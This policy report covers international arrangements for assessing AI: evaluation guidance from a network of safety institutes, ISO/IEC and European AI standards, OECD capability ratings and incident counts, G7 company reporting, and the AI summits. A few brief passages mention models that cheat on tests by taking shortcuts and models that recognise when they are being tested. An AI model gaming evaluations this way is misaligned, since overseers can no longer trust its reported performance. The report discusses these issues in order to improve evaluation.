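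Evaluators should first define the purpose of a test and exactly which ability it should measure. They should then check whether the test is still hard enough to separate the best models, and whether a model might have seen the answers in training. They should grade every model by the same rules, but they can vary the prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Following this advice, the three teams in 2024 would have had to decide before the reading test whether to measure the model's best performance or its typical performance.

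The document also explains how to refine prompts without inflating the score. It suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators explore with two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result. Evaluators who adjust prompts on the same questions they report may find wording that happens to suit those questions, and so overestimate the model's general ability. Evaluators should also keep full records, compare a sample of the AI judge's grades with human ones, and report the score's uncertainty.

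The guidance leaves out most of the harder work, including how to design new tests and interpret results. An evaluator could follow every step and still have no agreed way to tell a minister whether the score should cause alarm. The guidance also doesn't cover tests of agents and safeguards, which were the subjects of the second and third joint exercises, although according to the guidance many of the practices also apply to agents. Studies of how likely a model is to misbehave and how much it helps people carry out harmful tasks are excluded too.

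Even within this narrow scope, the members have not settled whether tests that use less computing power count as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. They also do not know how to measure whether a model has recognised a test when its output does not mention it.

Individual institutes have proposed answers to some of the wider questions. AISI summarises a French paper that recommends starting with light tests and considering which results would change a decision. A Canadian paper argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. The Network has not yet turned its members' papers into common guidance. It plans to work on agents next.

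The guidance is voluntary, even for the institute that coordinates the Network. To prevent cheating, the guidance advises evaluators to disable internet access where a test does not need it. AISI's test that reached real people that month did not clearly breach this advice, because the agents were meant to download tools. But the members had no common rule for when open internet access was an acceptable risk.

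### Could the Network become a shared assessor?

The Network can help governments agree on how to measure AI, but it is not yet equipped to measure it for them. It has no treaty and does not publish a regular report on the state of AI, though it could in principle host one. A ministry that wants to know what the newest models can do still has to look for results from individual institutes.

A member's involvement can vary greatly, as that of the United States has. It chaired the Network at its launch and helped lead the first joint test, but did not take part in the next two. It then hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025 and contributed much of the thinking behind the guidance. The other members managed without it in 2025, but they had only publicly available models to test. They could not as easily replace a member with access to unreleased American models.

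As a modest first step, institutes could repeat important published results on open-weight models. When one institute reports that such a model is dangerous or has weak safeguards, another could rerun part of the test, add a test of its own and publish the scores, naming the model. This would require money and staff but no treaty or permission from the developer. It would also make political interference harder, because officials in one country could not control what another country's institute found. For unreleased models, the developer would still have to give the second institute access, and the first institute would have to share enough of its private test to make the comparison fair.

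## What can standards bodies contribute, and how fast?

In the Network's first joint test, two teams got different scores partly because their software read the model's answers differently. Standards bodies exist to settle details of that kind. A standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised procedure, that fixes terms, test methods or requirements. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) identifies the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as the best-established international standards bodies for AI. Both are private organisations. In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act.

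An ISO/IEC standard usually takes about three years to develop, and Europe's first AI Act standard took longer. Governments can accept that pace for a shared vocabulary or a management procedure, but it is far too slow for a description of what AI can do.

### What governments get from a standard

The simplest benefit is a shared vocabulary. If one country counts near misses as AI incidents and another does not, their totals are not comparable. ISO and IEC have had a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. According to Fort, it had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 35 more. Fort also found that standards bodies had mostly defined terms for AI in general and had done much less on frontier models.

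A standard can also describe a test precisely enough for two laboratories to run it the same way. ISO/IEC's *JTC 1 SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists a standard on the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they perform when their input changes unexpectedly, and a series on data quality.

Other standards set requirements that an auditor can check. Checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard is called conformity assessment. The best-known standard of this kind in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI, decide who is responsible for them and audit its own work. A government that buys AI can ask suppliers for a certificate instead of inspecting each one itself.

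An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has the procedures the standard requires, but not whether its latest model can break into a network. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a hospital that uses a chatbot and the chatbot's developer can hold the same certificate.

The science is not ready for standards committees to set a pass mark for dangerous abilities. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers do not yet know how to build valid, reliable and comprehensive evaluations. They cite the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. High scores are also hard to interpret, since a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be little help to a novice who wants to make a weapon.

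Standards bodies should find it easier to agree on how to run and report a test than on the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Fort describes a 2024 plan in which NIST made a similar distinction. NIST considered terminology, shared testing practices and plans for responding to incidents ready for standards, but thought that interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, needed more basic research first. If a committee set a poor pass mark too early, governments could be stuck with it for years. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner.

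### How ISO and IEC make a standard

Members choose the subjects of ISO and IEC standards. One member proposes a standard and shows that there is demand for it, and the others decide whether to start work on it. SC 42's members are national standards bodies. "Participating" members have to vote and contribute to the work, while "observing" members can follow it and comment.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time for votes or comments | What it takes to continue |
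|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, with several offering experts |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | No fixed period | The experts consider the text ready |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus in the subcommittee |
| Enquiry draft | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks, after about 8 for translation | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
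| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no | 8 weeks | The same thresholds as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | Editors prepare the final text | About 6 weeks | – |

The votes, comment periods, translation and final editing take about a year even if every draft passes the first time. The committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, which saves about two months. Most of the rest of a standard's development time goes on writing drafts and answering comments.

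SC 42's first working group wrote ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) gives 26 August 2023 as the due date for publication. ISO's slowest regular schedule allows 36 months, which suggests that work began around August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The final draft is dated 22 September 2023. After the final vote, ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December, almost four months late.

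The delay did little harm, because a company can use the same procedure to assign responsibility for a 2020 model and a 2026 one. A standard that prescribed particular hacking exercises would become outdated much faster. AISI's two cyber ranges stopped being hard enough to test the best models within about a month of the first Mythos results, less time than national bodies get to vote on an enquiry draft. A useful standard for such tests would have to let testers choose the exercises and prescribe how they choose them, run them and report the results.

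### Europe's missed deadlines

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or police investigations. It leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that the company meets the parts of the law that the standard covers.

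The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC created a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act on 22 May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems concerned the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how the standards fitted together. JTC 21 missed the April deadline.

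The Commission considered whether an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could cover Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It decided that the standard could not, because ISO's management standards treat risk as anything that might affect an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and CEN's *Information technology* (2026) records a Slovenian edition from May 2026. However, certification to the standard still gives a company no presumption of conformity under Article 17.

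In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on any standard that passed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

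When the vote is skipped, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group spots a serious gap, companies may use the flawed version before it is fixed. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and the working groups still see each draft before the enquiry.

An amending EU law, the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. A recital in the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028.

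The first finished standard, EN 18286, came out that same month and covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect through the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was almost three years and five months after the Commission's request.

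EN 18286 covers one article of the Act, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything" is rather strong. Companies also need standards on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and the logs that AI systems keep. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that JTC 21's draft on risk management went out for enquiry only in May 2026. EN 18286 took roughly eight months to go from enquiry to adoption and another three to gain legal effect. At that pace, the risk management standard would appear in early 2027, just after the target date, and gain legal effect that spring. Companies would then have about eight months to apply it before their duties begin, which is not long for a large organisation.

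If JTC 21 fails to produce the standards, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate. Commission officials could probably produce a text sooner than JTC 21, but they would lose much of the engineering knowledge that companies bring to the committee.

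### Faster routes

ISO and IEC have a quicker type of document, the technical specification, for when a subject is still developing or members cannot yet agree on a full standard. It needs the support of two-thirds of the subcommittee's participating members that vote, but it skips the enquiry and final ballots. Members normally review it after three years and can then keep it, turn it into a full standard or withdraw it. SC 42 has used this route for documents on whether people can keep control of an automated AI system and on how to evaluate an AI system's quality. A technical specification suits AI testing better than a full standard because people expect it to change. But it has less agreement behind it, so a regulator has a weaker case for making companies follow it.

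NIST has tried to shorten the writing stage. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which its staff collect ideas from companies, researchers and other interested people, write a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body. Early topics included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. Starting from a decent text can save a committee months of drafting, but the national ballots take as long as before.

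Whoever writes the first draft chooses its structure and terms, and everyone else has to argue for changes. In an overview of its AI work, NIST (2026) says one aim of its testing centre is to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". That does not make NIST's drafts biased, but it does give other countries a reason to read them closely and to bring drafts of their own.

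In July 2026 NIST also began running new tests itself, through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. Organisations with unpublished data propose a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores every model in the same way. The data stay on a closed system, so developers cannot train their models on the answers. NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that will name each model and give the uncertainty of its score. This is more open than the Network's later joint exercises, which hid the models' names. The promise came a month after officials had reportedly told NIST's testing centre to pause its public reports.

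AITE started with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually, but it has not set dates for the programme's four phases because the pace depends on its own capacity and on who takes part.

A government can get comparable results from AITE without waiting for dozens of countries to vote. But none of the current tests measures a dangerous ability such as hacking, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns readers not to expect similar results on new tasks. Developers also decide whether to submit a model, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. AITE is most useful now for trying out methods that a committee could later turn into a standard.

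### Who writes the text, and who can afford to

Each country has one vote in SC 42, whatever its size. In August 2024 the subcommittee had 39 participating and 26 observing members. Countries without a testing institute, such as Rwanda and the Philippines, can therefore take part. The United States and China both take part, which gives SC 42 a reach that the Network lacks. CEN and CENELEC also consider population when counting votes on a standard, so Germany has more influence than Malta.

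These voting rules stop one country from imposing a standard, but they offer less protection against companies. National delegates vote on a text written by individual experts, many of whom work for or advise AI companies. Fort notes that national standards bodies mostly lack deep expertise in AI and depend on interested parties at home to tell them what position to take. If the only people advising several of these bodies work for the same few companies, those companies can influence several national votes.

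The other international bodies also have problems. Fort describes the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers as disproportionately American. Critics of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, complain that its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21. The group argued that a few large companies, especially the biggest technology firms, dominated the committee. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

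The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official statistics on how many experts came from industry. It pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, which would leave industry with less than half. But "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, something the complainant had wanted to know. A headcount also gives little idea of who writes most of the text.

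Outsiders cannot settle the matter because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the employers of JTC 21's experts. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform can see only which national body appointed each expert.

CEN and CENELEC answered that they had done more to inform the public about AI than they usually do for other standards. They cited a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body. But their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and the experts have usually made the main choices by the time a draft reaches the public.

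Taking part earlier takes time and money. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) announced a four-day JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen, and the working groups also meet in between. A large developer can pay an engineer to attend all of these meetings. The EU gives other groups grants averaging €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade unions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, gets €1.65 million. These grants have to cover work on every kind of product standard, not just AI.

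The money seems to help. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the quality management and risk management standards, and ANEC has experts in every working group, though ECOS mostly follows the AI work from a distance. The first two organizations' roles are hard to reconcile with the claim that large companies simply run the committee, but an organization can lead a working group without having enough people to check every clause.

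The Commission argues that industry has to play a central role, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to a ban, but publishing affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission also worries that disclosure could harm the standards bodies' business model. This concern is more convincing for draft texts, which the bodies hope to sell once finished, than for a list of names and employers.

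The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the finished standards properly, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires free access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but it did not decide whether the same applies to meeting minutes or the names of attendees. ISO and IEC still charge for most of their standards to fund their work. These charges make it harder for a poor country's ministry or a small charity to find out what a standard requires.

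### How national institutes could take part

Testing institutes have practical knowledge that standards committees need, but most have no formal role in setting standards. Fort proposed three ways to involve them and rated each for how quickly it could respond to changes in AI, how widely countries would accept the results and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Who would agree the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example |
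|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are Fort's judgements, and some of the examples are debatable. NIST had listed interpretability among the subjects needing more basic research, so it is an odd choice for the slowest route. Safety thresholds are also a doubtful first task for the Seoul group, because there is little agreement on what score would be dangerous.

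Fort meant the routes to work together. A small group of institutes could agree on a method quickly, use it for a while and then submit it to SC 42 for wider approval. Most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff for this. Unlike ISO and IEC, the institutes do not depend on sales, so they could publish their methods free of charge.

The Network's best practice document of July 2026 is close to what Fort envisaged for the Seoul group, although it is not a formal standard. The United States did not take part in two of the Network's three joint tests, which suggests that a small group of allies may be less dependable than Fort's rating implies. An agreement between the American and Chinese institutes looks harder to reach than it did in 2024, because NIST now attaches political aims to its work in the Network.

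SC 42 is slow, but the two countries already meet there. An institute cannot join directly, because a single organisation, usually the national standards body, represents each country. It can advise that organisation or ask it to nominate one of the institute's staff to a working group. Fort hopes that institutes would speak for the public interest and make it harder for industry to capture the process. They could at least give national bodies technical advice that does not come from a company. Whether that advice served the public would depend partly on the institute's independence from its own government, which the American centre has struggled to keep.

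Institutes could contribute without giving away their private test tasks. They could propose rules for how testers run an evaluation and what they report, such as the token limit, the safeguards they switched off and how often an AI judge disagreed with human graders. AISI could also draw on its experience with models that cheat and propose that testers check transcripts for shortcuts before they publish a score.

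## What evidence do the OECD, the G7 and the AI summits collect?

Some intergovernmental forums already publish figures on AI, while standards committees take years to agree on how to measure it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body with 38 mostly rich member countries, rates what AI systems can do and counts the incidents they are involved in. It also collects companies' accounts of how they manage risk, on behalf of the G7 group of large democracies. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park have commissioned evidence from others. Governments can discuss findings at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and in the new talks between the United States and China, but neither forum produces evidence.

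The OECD's material is free, and a minister can read it without a specialist's help. But its latest ratings of AI systems date from November 2024, and the rest of its material comes from news reports or from the companies.

### How the OECD rates AI systems

The OECD has compared the abilities of 15-year-olds through its PISA tests for more than twenty years, and its education research centre used that experience to assess AI. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts wrote nine five-level scales, each for a human ability such as language or vision. Level 1 covers problems that computers solved long ago, such as finding web pages, while a system at level 5 could do everything people can in that domain. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024.

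For each scale, the experts looked for the highest level at which the best existing systems performed reliably. They used benchmarks and competitions where they could. Few formal tests exist for social interaction, creativity or the upper levels of most scales, so the experts relied on their own judgement in those areas. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the results.

| Domain | Level | What held AI back in November 2024 |
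|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak reasoning, invented facts, no learning during use |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception and no sense of identity in chatbots |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models too error-prone for level 3 |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models stayed close to existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Difficulty with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
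| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Difficulty with large changes in lighting or in the objects themselves |
| Manipulation | 2 | Difficulty in cluttered or changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps and at working with people |

Each level in the table describes the best system of any kind in that domain, and no single product had all the abilities listed. AlphaZero, a Google program that plays board games, earned level 3 for creativity, while the experts considered chatbots typical of level 2. Sony's robot dog AIBO and the model behind ChatGPT both got level 2 for social interaction, the dog because it has a body and some basic perception, and the model because it remembers conversations well.

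The rules for awarding a level are also loose. One chapter requires AI to manage every aspect of an ability up to a given level, but the other requires only most aspects. Language models reached level 3 for language under the second rule, even though they reasoned poorly and made things up. The scales are also inconsistent about how hard it is to stop a model making things up. On the knowledge scale this isn't achieved until level 5, but on the metacognition scale a system can critically evaluate its own knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and calls the indicators a beta version.

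A bigger problem is that the ratings are old. When the experts placed problem solving at level 2, they had seen only a preview of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. The best systems have since made the large gains in mathematics that the UN Panel reported. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* said the ratings needed updating and that this would happen in early 2026. By June, the project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, still listed no new ratings.

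*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper from May 2026, uses the indicators to compare AI's abilities with what different occupations require. It finds that AI comes closest to matching routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from jobs that need contextual judgement and responsibility for complex decisions. The paper calls these capabilities "current", but the only ratings the OECD had published were 18 months old. A labour ministry should treat the results as describing AI in late 2024 unless it can confirm that the researchers rated newer systems.

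The OECD's scales should stay useful for longer than its ratings, because they end at full human ability, which AI has not yet reached. AISI's cyber ranges, by contrast, soon became too easy for the best models. The OECD also plans a monthly survey of AI experts, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, and hopes to start developing its own tests in 2027. Monthly answers from a fixed panel would do much to keep its evidence up to date. None of the nine scales measures a specific danger such as hacking, so a security ministry would still need other sources.

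### What the incident monitor counts

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, for example to people's health, their rights or critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news reports of both.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds and classifies events in the news. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD then sorts the events with language models, and in 2025 it used OpenAI's. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the most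 common label replaces the event's original one. Another model writes a summary from three articles and checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

All this happens within four days of an event, so the monitor is more current than any annual report. Its accuracy is harder to judge because the OECD does not verify the news stories. The number of new entries is also unclear, because the methodology gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

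At the start of December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries. That total counts every entry equally, although some are much more serious than others. The newest nine, dated 2 December, were six hazards and three incidents. Five of the hazards were warnings from politicians, public authorities or, in one case, Elon Musk, who had talked about human extinction in interviews. The incidents included a lawsuit against OpenAI on which no court had yet ruled, and a copyright settlement that Anthropic had reached well before that week. In a much more serious entry from 1 December, attackers using AI tools had broken into Canadian government networks and compromised 125,000 documents.

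The monitor also misses harm that never becomes news. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that cases in the press and academic publications are probably only a small subset of all incidents. A company may settle a complaint privately, and someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may not know that AI was involved. The public learned that AISI's test had reached real people because the institute chose to disclose it.

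*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined how the OECD's monitor covered American workers from January 2023 to August 2024. Of the 600 incidents listed as affecting them, 35% were future threats, compared with 25% across the whole monitor. In arts and entertainment the share was 70%. Ledford concludes that trackers based on news risk giving some sectors too much weight and depend on how journalists frame a story. The OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024, so the percentages may be different now, but the monitor still relies on the press.

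Incident counts depend heavily on who decides what to include. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, added 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Some were older cases, because Atherton had been searching non-English media for incidents the database had missed. At the two average rates the OECD has published, its monitor would have added between 900 and 2,700 entries in the same three months.

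For the same reason, the monitor does not reliably show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The OECD has written of an "exponential increase" in incidents, but its monitor shows that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if newspapers write more about AI every year. Neither figure gives the rate of harm, because nobody knows how often people use the systems involved. The reports are better evidence of what the press is paying attention to. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts them into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage.

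The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can record the same facts. The OECD also plans to let people submit cases directly, which would add some that journalists miss but also bring in unchecked claims. It hopes to include court rulings and regulators' decisions too, which would arrive more slowly but be much more reliable.

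### What became of the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the Canadian and French plan for an IPCC-like panel, merged with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024. The partnership had 44 members at the time, including India and Brazil, which do not belong to the OECD. Its name now appears on joint work such as the incident-reporting framework. The merger gave the partnership a larger secretariat and brought more countries into the OECD's work on AI, but China belongs to neither the partnership nor the OECD.

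The OECD has not revived the plan for a scientific panel. Its staff could write a synthesis, since they already have expert groups, statisticians and working relations with dozens of ministries. Researchers have suggested that the OECD could host an international report. But its members usually decide by consensus, so any large government could delay a formal statement it disliked, much as delegations do at the IPCC.

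The OECD partly avoids this by publishing much of its work without its members' formal endorsement. Its incident monitor, for instance, carries a warning that nobody should report its contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. Staff can therefore add an embarrassing case within days, but a government that dislikes it can also dismiss it quickly.

### What companies tell the G7

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan held the presidency, and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who followed the code. The OECD designed a questionnaire and launched it in February 2025. It publishes the answers online.

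*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside analysis. It reports that the framework's first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies had to describe how they identify risks, protect their systems, document what those systems can do, assign responsibility for incidents and label AI-generated content. The last two sections covered safety research and benefits to society.

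The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the first 19 organisations to answer. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, large Japanese firms such as NTT and SoftBank, and a preparatory school. Amazon, Meta and xAI were not on that first list, although Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) reports that Amazon had promised to take part. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that the total had reached only 25 by May 2026.

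Organisations could join the first round only if they were based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This excluded Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The G7 also has a wider "Friends Group" of 57 countries and one region that support the process, but their companies do not necessarily fill in the questionnaire.

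Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* points out that there is no process for evaluating companies' reports, even when they contain incorrect facts. It suggests that governments make reporting compulsory, through legislation or as a condition of public contracts and funding. That would increase the number of reports, but somebody would still have to check them.

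The answers are also difficult to compare. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 submissions, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Many questions were about whether an organisation did something, but not how. For example, companies replied that they had privacy policies but gave few details of how they kept personal information out of their training data.

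Some leading developers had the most to report but linked to documents they had already published instead of answering in full. They can change or delete those pages later. Most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, so a reader can learn that a company attacks its own models to find weaknesses, but not how often the attacks succeed.

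The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises 20 submissions more favourably. It reports that developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that larger firms were trying out watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content, although few organisations had adopted them. Some participants said that writing their submissions had helped their legal, technical and executive teams work together, a benefit that goes mainly to the companies.

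When it announced the analysis, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence cannot support a claim that strong, because the submissions are developers' own accounts of what they are doing, and the OECD had no access to the models or internal records that might have confirmed them.

Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they said it would penalise honesty. They have a point as long as nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admitted a weakness would rank below one that hid it. But a hospital or ministry choosing a supplier needs some way to compare the candidates. Bogen and colleagues recommend more structured questions, some figures and examples of a good answer, which would help with comparison without ranking the reports.

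The OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework in May 2026. It is simpler and is also open to companies that use or supply AI systems built by others, including small firms. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. Those that submitted by 1 September will feature in the next analysis, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Governments may learn more from the new version about how ordinary businesses manage AI. For understanding the risks of frontier models, however, full answers from the few companies that build them would be more useful than dozens of new participants.

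### What the summits commissioned

The Bletchley summit in November 2023 commissioned the Safety Report, which is still the most important evidence the summits have produced. The Seoul summit in May 2024 led to the Network of testing institutes. At Seoul, sixteen AI companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit. Some published late, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise, but outsiders could compare the frameworks that were published.

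Ministers in Seoul also promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, but its declaration contained no thresholds. A quick agreement might have been a bad one, but no permanent body was responsible for continuing the work after the ministers left.

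The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and focused more on investment, jobs and the public benefits of AI. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. The experts presented the first full edition of the Safety Report in Paris, and the OECD launched the G7 questionnaire there. Both projects continued despite the change of emphasis. Each had its own staff and did not depend on the wording of the declaration.

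The next summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on AI's effects in developing countries. Leading companies made voluntary promises to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The usage data would fill a gap, because the OECD can count incidents but not how often people use a system without trouble. As with the G7 questionnaire, the companies decide what to share. The OECD and Japan's communications ministry also used the summit to promote that questionnaire, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026).

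Each host can change the summit's name, guest list and priorities. That makes it easy to start new projects, and leaders' attention can help them get funding, but it is a poor arrangement for work that needs the same measurement every year. The work that lasted had a secretariat outside the summits, at AISI for the Safety Report and at the OECD for the company reports.

### Where governments discuss the findings

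The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. No other forum for discussing AI evidence has nearly as broad a reach, and many of the countries present have no testing institute and are not OECD members.

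The UN Panel's members presented their report on the first morning. The programme, eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), scheduled an hour for this, then three hours of speeches from governments and other groups on how to share the benefits of AI. The Panel had released the report only five days earlier, so a small ministry had little time to study it or ask a specialist for advice.

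The co-chairs later published a summary of the discussion. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging. The first is that AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build their own capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can benefit. The summary records the co-chairs' impressions of the debate and adds no evidence to the Panel's report, but it shows which findings governments took up. Governments were clearly more interested in unequal access than in the details of model testing.

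*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a rare opportunity when avenues for international cooperation are shrinking. The most useful result for an expert panel would be a list of questions that governments want answered before the next Dialogue in May 2027. A question from a country that imports all its AI, for example, could change which topics the Panel studies without affecting its findings.

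The United States and China have begun a much narrower effort. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Axios reported that after the two met again in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

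Finance officials were prominent in the preparations. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* names the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that in earlier talks China treated AI as one part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the American officials came mainly from the National Security Council and the State Department and focused on managing risks. Neither approach would produce a scientific assessment, and both governments have good reason to hide what their best models can do.

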